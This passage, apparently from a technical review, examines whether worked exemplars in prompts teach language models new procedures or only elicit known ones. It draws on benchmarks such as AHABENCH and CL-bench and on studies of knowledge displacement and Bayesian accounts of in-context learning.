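| Take a vote on each step | The same wrong step may win again | Most errors disappear |

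Voting on whole solutions, as Stechly and colleagues did, is much less informative because a single error can make two plans for a stack of 15 blocks differ. Even a model that gets most steps right may never produce the same plan twice.

By these standards, the addition experiment comes closest to showing that a model learned a usable procedure from its prompt, because Zhou and colleagues checked the individual steps and found that most of the errors were copying errors. The Blocksworld results leave the question open, because the Blocksworld team reported results for whole plans and didn't test single moves from taller stacks.

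A tester would also have to run the halfway test without exemplars, because a model that picks the right block from a correct position may not have needed a demonstration. Column addition, block stacking and the Tower of Hanoi all appear in textbooks, so the model may have learned them in training. Length generalisation can show that a model has a general procedure, but showing that the procedure came from the prompt requires a task the model can't do without exemplars.

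## Worked methods for problems that models fail unaided

The clearest sign that exemplars can teach would be a model that fails a problem unaided but solves it after reading a worked method. Studies from 2026 come closer to showing this than earlier ones did, because they use computations that models mostly get wrong, manuals full of invented rules, and research problems in physics. They give good evidence that a prompt can teach a model a method, but much less evidence that the model can then extend it beyond what the prompt showed.

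### A computation with its code

Cheng and colleagues built AHABENCH to test whether models learn during long collaborations with people. Its teaching part has 50 single-step problems in the style of Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people solve by programming. It compares giving the model only the answer with giving it the answer, an explanation and code. The model then gets the same problem with different inputs, with the teaching still in its prompt. It can run Python throughout and has two hours per attempt.

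The table gives the percentage of the second versions (50 in total) that each model solved, counting unanswered attempts as wrong. The unaided scores are calculated from the number of attempts each model answered and the share of those it got right. The last two columns count the unanswered attempts.

| Model | Unaided (%) | After the answer alone (%) | After the answer, explanation and code (%) | Unanswered, answer alone | Unanswered, explanation and code |
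|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 34 | 34 | 78 | 27 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 20 | 32 | 64 | 23 | 12 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 8 | 10 | 64 | 25 | 15 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0 | 6 | 94 | 13 | 1 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Thinking | 0 | 0 | 90 | 12 | 1 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0 | 0 | 36 | 44 | 32 |
| Hy3 Preview | 0 | 0 | 44 | 38 | 22 |

Qwen 3.6 Plus solved none of the problems unaided, 6% when given an answer and 94% when given the method. The layout of the answer can't explain the rise from 6% to 94%, because both kinds of teaching include a correct answer. Chance can't explain it either, because a model that fails 50 problems out of 50 probably has an average success rate below 6%.

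GPT-5.4's results are harder to interpret. The gains reported earlier cover only the 23 problems that it answered in all three conditions. It got 13 of these right unaided, 17 after seeing an answer and 22 after seeing the method. Over all 50 problems, it solved 17 unaided and 17 after seeing an answer, so the gain from seeing an answer disappears. It left 13 problems unanswered when unaided, but 27 after seeing an answer.

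Most of the method's benefit also came from fewer unanswered attempts. GPT-5.4 solved 39 problems with the explanation and code, 22 more than with the answer alone. Of those 22, 17 reflect fewer unanswered attempts and 5 fewer wrong answers. Some unanswered attempts may have failed because of a server or connection error, which is unrelated to the method. Others ran out of time, and a better method could have helped with those, since a poor one often produces a slow program.

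This hardly matters for two other models. Of the attempts they answered, Qwen 3.6 Plus got 8% right when shown an answer and 96% when shown the method, and DeepSeek v3.2 Thinking got 0% and 92%.

### A method the model may have known

The explanation might only have reminded the models of a method they had learned in training. People have discussed solutions to many of Project Euler's public problems online. Cheng and colleagues kept some of their problems close to the originals and made others harder. Among answered attempts, the models' unaided accuracy was 16.5% on the close versions and 8.7% on the harder ones. That gap could reflect the added difficulty as well as the models' lesser familiarity with the harder problems.

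In some cases the method clearly came from the model. On one problem, GPT-5.4 saw only an answer, not the reference code. It wrote a program that builds its result from smaller cases, fixed a syntax error, changed the inputs for the second version and got the right answer. On another problem, Gemini reused its own formula on the new input, while Qwen 3.6 Plus rewrote much of its program after seeing the correct answer and was still wrong.

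A prompt that named the technique without explaining it would help settle this. If Qwen 3.6 Plus had solved most of the problems after reading only "use dynamic programming", the explanation would have been mainly a cue. AHABENCH has no such condition, and it doesn't separate the explanation from the code. It does show that Qwen 3.6 Plus and DeepSeek v3.2 Thinking needed something that was in neither the question nor the answer.

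### Passing on a procedure and learning one

The code raises a different doubt, about whether the model learns the procedure or only copies the demonstration with new inputs. A prompt transmits a procedure if it lets the model carry out the procedure on another problem of the same kind while the demonstration is still in the prompt. Learning the procedure in a fuller sense means being able to use it on problems that can't be solved by such copying.

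An invented example shows the difference. Suppose a prompt explains how to count the ways to fill a strip of length n with tiles of length 2 and 3. The last tile is one or the other, so the count is

f(n) = f(n − 2) + f(n − 3),

and the prompt includes a program that computes it for a strip of length 20. To answer for length 50, a model need only change one number and run the program. But suppose the next question forbids placing two tiles of length 3 side by side. Now any tile of length 3 at the end must follow a tile of length 2, unless it is the first tile, and for strips of length 5 or more the rule becomes

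f(n) = f(n − 2) + f(n − 5).

A model could find the second formula if it understood why the first one works, but if it could only rerun the program, it would give the wrong count.

AHABENCH tests the easier case, since both versions of a problem share the same computation. A model can score well by recognising which values in the code to change, because the computer then calculates the answer. That is enough for the teaching account, as defined at the start, provided the model couldn't have used the procedure otherwise. But someone who hears that a model "learned" to solve these problems would probably expect it to solve the second question about the tiles too.

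The benchmark's longer problems chain two to five computations, with ten problems of each length. When the examples gave only answers, no model solved more than two of the ten at any length, and most solved none. When they included explanations and code, Qwen 3.6 Plus solved five, eight, three and seven of the problems with two, three, four and five computations, respectively. Here too, the model receives code for the parts, so success shows that it can adapt and run several programs in sequence. The scores are imprecise with only ten problems per length, as their uneven pattern suggests.

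Another part of AHABENCH comes closer to the fuller sense of learning. A model reads an incomplete story and asks up to 20 questions to work out what really happened. It plays six stories with shrinking hints, seeing the solution and a sample dialogue after each, and then a seventh with no hints. It can't copy the earlier solutions, but the earlier rounds demonstrate ways of asking, such as checking early whether an important object is what it seems.

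Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 37.1 out of 100 on the final stories, 12.6 points more than it scored on the same stories without seeing earlier ones. The other four models changed by between −3.8 and +5.9 points, and none of those changes is clearly different from zero. So one model of five seems to have learned a strategy from solved cases, though it scored far higher, about 86, when the prompt contained the full sample dialogue for the story it was working on. The benchmark has only seven stories, so it could easily miss a small improvement in the other models.

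### Up to 128 worked exemplars

Early chain-of-thought prompts contained few examples partly because models had short context windows. Recent models can take a hundred examples or more. If a model learns a procedure from its prompt, more examples might help, as more practice problems help a student.

Chung and colleagues tested up to 128 exemplars with rationales on school mathematics, competition problems from MATH and questions about detective novels. Models without special training in reasoning, such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, gave unstable results that often got worse with more exemplars. Even Llama 3.3, with 70 billion weights, sometimes lost accuracy. But the same kind of model improved steadily on simple classification tasks. Models trained to reason at length, including QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, did better on mathematics with more exemplars.

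The gains are less regular than that summary suggests. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two of the reasoning models with exemplars in their original order.

| Model and task | 16 exemplars | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, geometry | 66.2 | 65.8 | 65.1 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, number theory | 86.7 | 88.0 | 86.3 | 90.9 |
| Qwen3-14B, detective novels | 76.0 | 74.0 | 70.8 | 72.7 |
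| GPT-5.2, geometry | 76.0 | 74.7 | 75.4 | 75.8 |
| GPT-5.2, number theory | 89.6 | 91.1 | 88.6 | 91.5 |
| GPT-5.2, detective novels | 80.5 | 82.5 | 83.8 | 85.7 |

On geometry, Qwen3-14B improved only with the last doubling of exemplars, and GPT-5.2 never improved. On the detective novels, extra exemplars helped GPT-5.2 and seem to have hurt Qwen3-14B.

Chung and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B wrote 24% less reasoning on geometry problems with 128 exemplars than with 16, while its accuracy rose. They suggest that the model had learned the procedures and needed less reasoning. It could also have been imitating the length of the solutions in the prompt, which are much shorter than the reasoning such models usually produce.

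They also switched off the models' reasoning mode and kept the 128 exemplars. Qwen3-14B's geometry score fell from 73.1% to 65.8%, which fits their idea that models need to reason to use exemplars well. But reasoning helps on geometry even without exemplars, so they would also have to test a prompt without exemplars to show that reasoning and exemplars work together.

### How strong the corruption test is

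The main evidence that these models learn procedures comes from the test in which every exemplar had the first exemplar's rationale. Each score in this comparison corresponds to a whole number of the 479 geometry test problems in MATH, so the table gives the number of problems solved.

| Model | Rationales | 16 exemplars | 128 exemplars | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | valid | 276 | 321 | 45 |
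| Qwen3-8B | first one repeated | 276 | 315 | 39 |
| Qwen3-14B | valid | 317 | 350 | 33 |
| Qwen3-14B | first one repeated | 321 | 338 | 17 |

With 128 exemplars, the smaller model solved only 6 more problems when the rationales were valid, and the larger model solved 12 more. Chung and colleagues describe these differences as clear drops, but they could be noise. If swapping the rationales changed the outcome on one problem in ten, or about 48 problems, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 7. By that standard, the smaller model's result is unremarkable, though the larger model's is some evidence of a real effect.

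Qwen3-14B scored between 71.8% and 74.3% depending on the order of the same 128 valid exemplars. This range is about as wide as the gap between its scores with valid and repeated rationales.

As the last column of the table shows, going from 16 to 128 exemplars helped Qwen3-8B solve 39 more problems when all the rationales were the same and 45 more when each one solved its own problem. So 87% of the benefit of extra exemplars didn't depend on rationales that matched their questions. For Qwen3-14B the share was about half. The models may have gained from the extra questions and answers, or from something general, such as a longer prompt. If they also learned procedures from the rationales, that explains only a modest part of the improvement, and perhaps none of it in the smaller model.

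Another experiment in the same paper gives better evidence that models take methods from exemplars. For each test question, the team chose exemplars with either the most similar or the least similar questions. Similar exemplars helped on classification but did worse than dissimilar ones on geometry, number theory and the detective novels. In one test problem, the model must find a length in a right-angled triangle with a line drawn to its longest side. The most similar exemplar also involves right-angled triangles, but its method relies on angles of 60 degrees and doesn't work for the test problem. If models ignored the rationales, a badly matched method should do little harm. However, a prompt full of near-identical questions also offers less variety, which could itself lower scores.

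### Better order, and the model's own words

Chung and colleagues think exemplars work like a textbook, in which each chapter should follow smoothly from the one before. To measure smoothness, they turned each exemplar into a vector e (a list of numbers that represents its content) and looked at the angle between successive moves:

θᵢ = the angle between (eᵢ − eᵢ₋₁) and (eᵢ₊₁ − eᵢ).

The angle is small when the content keeps changing in roughly the same direction and large when it turns abruptly. Across random orders of the same exemplars, those with smaller angles tended to give higher accuracy, with a correlation of about 0.55 in magnitude. Arranging 64 exemplars to reduce the angles raised GPT-5.2's geometry score from 75.4% to 80.8%.

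That is a larger effect than replacing the rationales had on either Qwen3 model, and the prompt contained no added method. The result is compatible with teaching, since a student also learns more from a well-ordered textbook. But a smooth prompt might also be easier to continue for a model that already knows the geometry, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Models often did better with exemplar solutions they had written themselves than with the correct ones supplied with the dataset. With 128 exemplars on number theory, Qwen3-14B averaged 94.4% with its own solutions and 91.2% with the dataset's. On geometry, Llama-3.1-8B did better even when its own solutions had reached wrong answers, averaging 35.6% with 16 of them and 23.6% with 16 correct solutions from the dataset.

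Solutions by a stronger model were not reliably better either. With 16 exemplars, Qwen3-8B averaged 86.3% on number theory using solutions written by Qwen3-14B and 83.6% using its own. With 128 exemplars, it averaged 81.2% using Qwen3-14B's solutions and 88.5% using its own.

Chung and colleagues explain this by saying that a model learns best from reasoning it can follow, as pupils learn best from material just beyond what they can do alone. Unlike that material, a model's own solutions contain nothing beyond what it could already write, and the ones that helped Llama-3.1-8B ended in wrong answers. As with the self-written exemplars in analogical prompting, the benefit must come mostly from cueing a method or style the model already had.

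### Rules that exist only in the prompt

A more direct way to test learning from a prompt is to make up the subject matter. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CL-bench*, had experts write 500 long documents containing knowledge unlikely to be in a model's training data. Some describe the laws of an invented country or the syntax of an invented programming language, some alter real facts, and others draw on obscure or very recent material. The benchmark asks 1,899 questions about the documents. Without the documents, a model answered under 1% of the questions correctly.

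This benchmark tests whether a model can get a procedure from its prompt, but it doesn't use few-shot prompting, because its documents mostly state rules and procedures instead of showing solved problems. About a quarter of the tasks require the model to follow a procedure, such as a troubleshooting routine or a workflow, and GPT-5.1 solved 23.8% of those. Over the whole benchmark, it solved 23.7% of tasks with high reasoning effort and 21.2% with low. The ten models tested averaged 17.2%. The hardest tasks, with an average of 11.8%, required working out a law from data or reasoning inside a simulated environment.

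In one task, the document is the manual for a fleet of delivery drones. The user wants to send hazardous material in gusty wind and asks for a command that would bypass the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro correctly replied that the manual contains no such command. But its safe plan left out the required request for airspace clearance and didn't fill in the drone's number or the destination. The response met two of the four criteria and so failed the task.

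The scores are low partly because a reply has to meet all of a task's criteria, about 17 on average. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* that GPT-5.1 met 76% of the individual criteria but solved only 22.6% of the tasks. It missed exactly one criterion on 281 tasks. If those had counted as successes, its score would have been about 37%.

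Three quarters of those single misses concerned local rules about how a reply should look or what it must include, rather than facts. For example, a document might require a log to contain a certain warning, word for word, whenever an event number is missing. A model that reports that the number is missing but leaves out the warning fails. Most of these rules appear in the document but not in the question.

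Zhong and colleagues had models list a document's requirements, draft a reply, check it against the list and repair it. GPT-5.1's score rose from 22.6% to 28.1%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 16.1% to 22.3%. The lists covered 94% of the relevant hidden criteria. Si, Zhao and colleagues ran a similar experiment in *From Context to Skills* (2026), using several copies of a model to set questions on a document, answer them and turn the failures into written advice. Adding that advice to GPT-5.1's prompt raised its score from 21.1% to 25.8%.

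In both cases, the document already contained everything that helped. The model could extract the rules when asked to, but often didn't apply them unprompted. A single answer can therefore involve both teaching, when the document supplies a rule, and elicitation, when a second instruction gets the model to use it. Dou and colleagues similarly write that the knowledge in their tasks is new, while the ability to reason with it comes from the model.

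Scores from different studies are hard to compare because a language model does the grading. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4, a later model than GPT-5.1, solved only 70 of 1,875 tasks (3.7%) when it also graded the answers. The paper attributes this mainly to format errors and possibly to a strict grader, and treats the result as supplementary, so the low score isn't good evidence of a decline in ability. Stronger models have since overtaken those with the higher scores, so those scores probably understate what the best systems of late 2026 can do.

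### Worked examples in theoretical physics

The last case is closest to how a researcher might use worked exemplars. In *LLMs with in-context learning for Algorithmic Theoretical Physics*, Hell and Thiele (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 nine problems about small disturbances in theories of gravity. The calculations follow a known recipe, but the details vary and are easy to get wrong. Nobody had published solutions to eight of the problems, because the theory they use is recent. Claude could run Maple, a program for symbolic algebra, for up to 100 turns. Hell and Thiele compared four kinds of help.

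| Help in the prompt | Approximate length (tokens) | Problems solved, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten worked examples with code | 60,000 | 5 |
| Three of those, chosen for breadth | 18,000 | 5 |
| Three examples, one of them written to address earlier failures | 24,000 | 7 |
| A description of the method, without code | 2,000 | 3 |

Hell and Thiele conclude that worked examples are essential and that a description isn't enough. But they ran each of the nine problems only once, so a difference between 3 and 7 could well be luck. They also didn't test a prompt without help, so we can't tell how many problems Claude would have solved on its own.

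The seven successes should also count for less because the two physicists wrote the new example after seeing which problems Claude had failed, and then tested it on the same nine problems. They also added some advice to the prompt, including a one-sentence definition of "flat background". Three of the four failures with the broad set had occurred because Claude took the term to mean an expanding universe instead of empty, unchanging space. Claude solved all three with the new prompt, but the definition clarified the question rather than improving the method.

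Claude's working is more informative than the totals. One of the nine problems concerns a well-known model of the early universe. With the ten examples and with the broad set, Claude solved it by introducing an extra field that simplifies the equations, a trick it must have known from training. After reading the new example, which handles the difficult terms directly, Claude handled them directly too and again got the right result. So a worked example can change which method a model uses, even when the model already has one that works.

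The new set of examples also made Claude fail two problems it had solved with the broad set. Both times, it left out disturbances in an additional field. The example the physicists had removed covered a step of this kind, and the remaining three did not. When they let Claude reason before replying on one of these problems, it made the same omission. We would expect this of a model that takes its procedure from the examples and follows them as if they were complete. It is also a case of transmission without the fuller kind of learning, since a physicist who understood the method would know to disturb every field in the theory.

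With only a description, Claude carried out few of its calculations in Maple. It restarted the program nine times per problem on average, compared with about twice when it had examples, and the three problems it solved were particularly simple. On one of the others, it never settled on an approach. But the description contained no code, so the examples may have helped as much by showing how to do these calculations in Maple as by showing the physics. *AHABENCH* leaves the same question open. Testing these models separately on examples with only the reasoning and examples with only the code would show which they were missing.

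## When examples displace a method the model already knows

In Hell and Thiele's physics experiment, a new worked example led Claude to replace a method it knew with the one in the example, and it still got the right answer. A model can also replace a method that works with one that doesn't. Neither the teaching account nor the elicitation account predicts this, because whether correct examples add a method or bring out a known one, the model should do at least as well after reading them.

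### Sixty scientific problems

Jang and colleagues wrote 60 problems using laws from university courses, 12 each in economics, chemistry, physics, biology and geoscience. Each problem gives measurements, and the model has to infer hidden quantities from them and then compute an answer. For example, the model might get temperature readings from a cooling object and have to work out the surrounding temperature and the cooling rate, then predict when the object will reach 30°C.

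GPT-5.2 attempted 50 versions of each problem without exemplars and 50 with ten exemplars. The exemplars followed the same law as the test problem but gave measurements and a correct answer without a rationale. Both prompts told the model to show its reasoning. GPT-4o then used that reasoning to sort the answers into three groups: those derived from a known law, those fitted to numbers in the prompt, and hybrids that used a formula but took some values from the exemplars.

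| Field | Correct, no exemplars (%) | Correct, ten exemplars (%) | Derived from a law, no exemplars (%) | Derived from a law, ten exemplars (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 88.3 | 72.7 | 100.0 | 80.3 |
| Chemistry | 66.0 | 59.8 | 91.8 | 81.3 |
| Physics | 85.0 | 85.2 | 99.8 | 93.8 |
| Biology | 71.2 | 72.5 | 87.8 | 74.7 |
| Geoscience | 55.3 | 68.7 | 85.7 | 65.7 |
| All | 73.2 | 71.8 | 93.0 | 79.2 |

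Overall accuracy fell by only 1.4 points, but that average combines a large loss in economics with a large gain in geoscience. The share of answers derived from a law fell in every field, including biology and physics, where accuracy hardly changed. Jang and colleagues call this knowledge displacement.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3 showed the same pattern in accuracy, losing 6 to 10 points in economics and gaining 10 to 18 in geoscience. The evidence about methods comes from GPT-5.2 alone. A single exemplar lowered its economics score to 76.4%. Reynolds and McDonell similarly found that a single example lowered GPT-3's translation scores.

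A few problems account for much of the change in accuracy. About a third of the loss in economics came from one problem, about the income a consumer needs, on which accuracy fell from 76% to 14%. Without the two most extreme problems in each field, accuracy still fell by 9.2 points in economics but rose by only 4.6 in geoscience.

### Interpolating instead of deriving

One of the economics problems concerns a Cournot market, in which two firms each decide how much to produce and the total sets the price. If the price is P = a − bQ for a total quantity Q, and each unit costs c to make, the firms end up producing

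Q = 2(a − c) / (3b).

The task is to find the consumer surplus, which is what the goods are worth to buyers minus what buyers pay for them. It equals ½(a − P)Q, or ½bQ².

Without exemplars, GPT-5.2 derived a quantity of 66.7 and a surplus of 1,481.5, which is correct. With exemplars, it derived the same quantity but didn't use the formula for the surplus. It found the exemplars with the nearest quantities, 60 and 70, whose surpluses were 1,216.5 and 1,706.5, and went two thirds of the way from one to the other:

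1,216.5 + 0.67 × 490.0 = 1,544.8.

That is about 4% too high because interpolating on quantity alone ignores the slope b. The surplus also depends on b, which is about 0.68 and 0.70 in the two exemplars but 0.67 in the test problem.

GPT-5.2 solved this problem every time without exemplars and 74% of the time with them. With exemplars, it still used the theory to find the quantity. Most of the change across the 60 problems was toward hybrid answers like these, which combined theory with fitting to numbers. With exemplars, 416 fewer of the 3,000 answers came purely from a law, while 302 more were hybrids and 114 more were fitted to numbers alone.

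### Why geoscience improved

In geoscience, GPT-5.2 often used the right law and still got the wrong answer. In one problem, sediment settles through water about 10.7 deep in a time of 132.2, and the task is to find the new time after the depth shifts by about 5.3. Without exemplars, GPT-5.2 subtracted the shift and got 66.6, but with them it added the shift and got the expected answer, 197.7. Its accuracy on this problem rose from 26% to 100%.

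Jang and colleagues describe the second answer as pattern-fitting with no physics. But GPT-5.2 reached it by multiplying the old time by the ratio of the depths, as a constant settling speed implies. Both answers use the same law and differ only in the direction of the shift. The exemplars seem to have clarified the question, as they did for some ambiguous BBH tasks.

This may have happened in other geoscience problems too. Among answers still derived from a law, accuracy rose from 54.1% to 71.6% with exemplars. There were 120 fewer of these answers, but the number of correct ones rose slightly, from 278 to 282. So the exemplars also helped GPT-5.2 apply laws it already knew.

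When Jang and colleagues replaced the scientific terms with made-up ones and left the mathematics unchanged, exemplars helped in every field. In economics, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell to 2.5% without exemplars but was 40.0% with ten. The model evidently relies on a problem's vocabulary to choose a law. Even exemplars without rationales help when that vocabulary is missing, but they can lead the model away from a better method when it is present.

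### What the worked exemplars disclosed

The main experiment didn't use few-shot chain-of-thought prompting, because its exemplars had no rationales. A control experiment added rationales. In one version, the exemplars gave full derivations for other problems in the same field, and in the other, they gave the formula and full derivation for the tested problem.

| Exemplars | Economics | Chemistry | Physics | Biology | Geoscience |
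|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.3 | 66.0 | 85.0 | 71.2 | 55.3 |
| Answers only, same problem | 72.7 | 59.8 | 85.2 | 72.5 | 68.7 |
| Worked, other problems in the field | 77.5 | 62.2 | 85.6 | 69.2 | 66.9 |
| Worked, same problem | 99.7 | 98.9 | 99.4 | 99.2 | 98.6 |

Jang and colleagues regard the scores of about 99% as procedural copying, because GPT-5.2 could read the whole procedure in its prompt. Their appendix says that the derivation was "for the test problem itself" but doesn't print the template, so it is unclear how much the model copied. If the derivation used the test's own numbers, the model could have copied the answer, but if it used other numbers, as in the rest of the study, the model had to carry out the procedure on new ones.

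In the second case, the control is good evidence that worked exemplars can transmit a procedure. GPT-5.2 scored 0% on an economics problem about prices in an exchange economy, both without exemplars and with exemplars that gave only answers. With worked exemplars, it failed only one of 360 economics attempts, so it solved this problem at least 29 times out of 30. But it may have already known the theory and misread the question, as it seems to have done with the sediment.

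Derivations for other problems recovered only about a third of the loss in economics. Jang and colleagues conclude that displacement persists even when every exemplar contains reasoning. For this condition, though, they report only accuracy, which they argue can't show which method a model used. GPT-5.2 may have tried to apply another problem's formula, for instance. The same kind of exemplar raised the geoscience score by nearly 12 points. Seven of the 12 geoscience problems involve a shift in some quantity, so a worked solution to one could show which way to apply the shift in another.

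In every field, accuracy was higher with correct rationales for the same problem than without exemplars, so these rationales didn't displace anything whose loss hurt accuracy. Accuracy fell when the exemplars left out the method or demonstrated a different one.

### Other explanations for the loss

Displacement explains only part of the drop in economics. Among answers that GPT-4o still classed as derived from a law, accuracy fell from 88.3% to 78.2%. This decline accounts for about half of the 94 additional wrong answers, in which the model used the same method but applied it less accurately.

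The wording of the prompts may be partly responsible. Without exemplars, the prompt ended with "Solve step by step", but with them it ended with "Answer=", which invites an immediate reply. This could matter a great deal for GPT-5.2, because Jang and colleagues apparently ran it with its separate reasoning stage off. They set its temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero, and according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, the model accepts a temperature setting only when that stage is off. The guide recommends that users then encourage the model to think or outline its steps. The experiment needs a version with ten exemplars that ends with "Solve step by step", and another with the reasoning stage on.

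Some of Jang and colleagues' other tests suggest that wording is not the whole explanation. When they asked the model to check its answer by deriving it again from first principles, it scored only 62.9% on economics. Naming the law in the prompt gave 67.9%, and having the model state the formula before it saw the exemplars gave 75.4%. Even that was well below the score without exemplars, so the model could do worse with the right formula in its context than with no help.

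The classification also has limits. GPT-4o's labels matched the consensus of two human labellers on 96 of 100 written solutions, so the labels are consistent, but a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. The hybrid group also makes the comparison uneven, because a model can hardly take values from exemplars it hasn't been given. Finally, a solution can use a law without naming it, as in the sediment problem.

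To avoid relying on written reasoning, Jang and colleagues measured the probabilities that three small open models gave to the correct answer and to the answer from a straight-line fit to the exemplars. Adding exemplars raised the probability of the fitted answer and lowered that of the correct one in all three models. This supports displacement, though these models have only 7 or 8 billion parameters and may not behave like GPT-5.2.

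### When a few-shot score understates ability

GPT-5.2 scored 72.7% in economics with exemplars and 88.3% without them, so a tester who had only the first score would have underestimated its ability. A score with exemplars is only a lower bound on a model's ability, as are the answer-only scores that Wei and colleagues warned about.

The problem also occurs with ordinary worked solutions. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested Mathstral-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, on GSM8K. It scored 83.8% when given only the question and at most 74.2% with human-written exemplars. With exemplars it had generated from the question alone, it scored up to 83.6%, and with exemplars it had generated when told to think step by step, up to 85.5%. The loss therefore probably came from imitating an unfamiliar style. By contrast,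 Llama-3.1-8B, which sometimes answers before it reasons, scored a misleadingly low 67.3% when given only the question and up to 80.3% with human-written exemplars.

Exemplars with better solutions can still lower accuracy. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave five reasoning models long solutions by DeepSeek-R1 to problems resembling the test question. One exemplar lowered accuracy on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition by roughly 6 to 16 points, and three lowered it by up to 35. In one test problem, nobody may sit between two occupied chairs. The exemplar involved a rule against adjacent pairs, and the model copied that stricter rule into the chair problem. The solutions did contain something useful, because accuracy rose above the level without exemplars when models first extracted a strategy from the exemplar and then solved the problem without seeing the exemplar's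 solution.

Exemplars can even reverse a ranking of models. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared a request for step-by-step reasoning with three successful worked solutions on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. With the worked solutions, Ministral 3 fell from 87.5% to 68.1% and Gemma 4 rose from 67.7% to 77.9%, which turned Ministral's 20-point lead into a 10-point deficit. In Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), three models all scored about 50% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, when given one exemplar, but scored 60.4%, 51.9% and 34.7% without exemplars. The sampling settings also differed, so the exemplar may not account for the whole change.

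Exemplars still help in many settings. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, intact exemplars raised accuracy on a logical reasoning test in 14 of 16 comparisons, which included recent Gemma and Qwen models. *TextReasoningBench* (2026) found that four exemplars slightly improved GPT-5.2's classification of news articles.

Knowledge and exemplars can also work together. Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi (2024), in *Learning vs Retrieval*, had older models estimate quantities such as used-car prices. The models did best when given both exemplars and the variables' real names, which let them use what they knew about cars. Exemplars can refine a rough estimate of a used car's price because no exact law determines it. The Cournot problem has an exact formula, and replacing it with interpolation can only reduce accuracy.

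Equal average scores can also hide changes in which questions a model answers correctly. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *RCCM*, tested a Qwen model with two reasoning prompts. It answered 88 of 120 questions correctly with each prompt, but the two sets of 88 were different. Comparing individual answers reveals these changes, but not the method the model used. In geoscience, for example, about a third of GPT-5.2's correct answers with exemplars lacked a correct derivation.

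A tester can learn more from the answers by choosing problems on which the methods give different results. In the Cournot problem, the tester could pair a quantity close to those in the exemplars with a demand slope far from any of theirs. Interpolating on quantity would then give a surplus far from the correct one, so the answer itself would suggest which method the model had used.

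## Recognising a task and learning one inside the network

A model's answer can suggest which method it used, but not whether the method came from its training or from its prompt. Researchers have therefore also theorised about what a network could be doing with exemplars, and have looked inside networks to check. They distinguish between task recognition, where the model uses exemplars to identify a task it already knows from training, and task learning, where it uses them to acquire a mapping or method it did not learn in training. In some of their theories, the same model does both.

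### Choosing among known tasks

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) assume, as Jiao and colleagues do, that a hidden concept lies behind every training document. A short biography, for example, tends to move from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer the concept from the text so far, and it can infer the concept behind a prompt in the same way. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 continues "Marie Curie was" with "Polish".

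If we call the concept a task, Bayes' rule gives

p(task | prompt) ∝ p(prompt | task) × p(task).

The prior, p(task), reflects how common the task was in training, and p(prompt | task) is how likely the prompt would be under that task. The model averages the predictions for each task, weighted by p(task | prompt).

Two of the exemplars in *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* are Japan → Tokyo and France → Paris, which could illustrate either capitals or largest cities. Suppose the prior is 90% for capitals and 10% for largest cities. These exemplars fit both tasks equally well, so they don't change the odds. Suppose the prompt also includes Australia → Sydney, which has a probability of 0.95 under the largest-city task and 0.05 under the capitals task, since writers sometimes make mistakes. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095 and 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, which puts the largest-city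 task at 68%. Turkey → Istanbul, with the same probabilities, raises it to 98%. The model should then answer New York for the United States instead of Washington, although the prompt contained no information about either city.

Exemplars help more when they identify the task clearly. In the same paper, a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters had to name the sport associated with a country. It got 60% right after eight exemplars that pointed to one rule, and 20% after eight that fitted several rules.

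Xie and colleagues tested their theory on small networks trained on artificial text generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number of exemplars and with the length of each one. The effect of length suggests one way rationales could help without teaching anything, because a longer exemplar contains more evidence about the task. When the prompts came from concepts outside the original five, in-context learning failed. This test is cleaner than any on GPT-3 could be, because the researchers made the training data and knew what it lacked.

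The formula predicts that failure. If p(task) is zero, the product is zero however many exemplars the prompt contains, so under this theory a model can't learn a wholly new task from a prompt. But a new combination of known parts might have a prior above zero. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab describes an invented task in which GPT-3 learned almost perfectly to label sports as animals and vegetables as sports. The correct pairings mattered, so GPT-3 must have taken them from the prompt. The post suggests that it combined familiar categories with the familiar operation of swapping labels. That may be right, but if every combination of known operations has a prior above zero, the theory rules out very little.

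Exemplar order is another difficulty for the Bayesian account. If the exemplars are independent given the task, p(prompt | task) is the product of their probabilities, so their order shouldn't matter. But order affected accuracy in Chung and colleagues' experiments, and changed it by 10 to 40 points in Xie and colleagues' own networks. Xie and colleagues' full theory allows for noise from the unnatural jumps between exemplars, such as the one from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". *AutoElicit* (2024) cites a more general objection, that language models violate the martingale property, which constrains how a Bayesian learner's predictions can change when the order of the data carries no information. Bayesian inference is therefore probably an idealisation of what models do with a prompt.

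### Fitting a new function

The rival theory is that the network fits a function to the exemplars while it reads them. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022) proves that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can carry out a step of gradient descent on an exemplar. Gradient descent is the method that developers use to train networks, and it repeatedly adjusts numbers to reduce an error. For a function of the form y = wx, leaving out an optional penalty on large values of w, the step is

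w′ = w − 2α(wx − y)x,

where α sets the step size.

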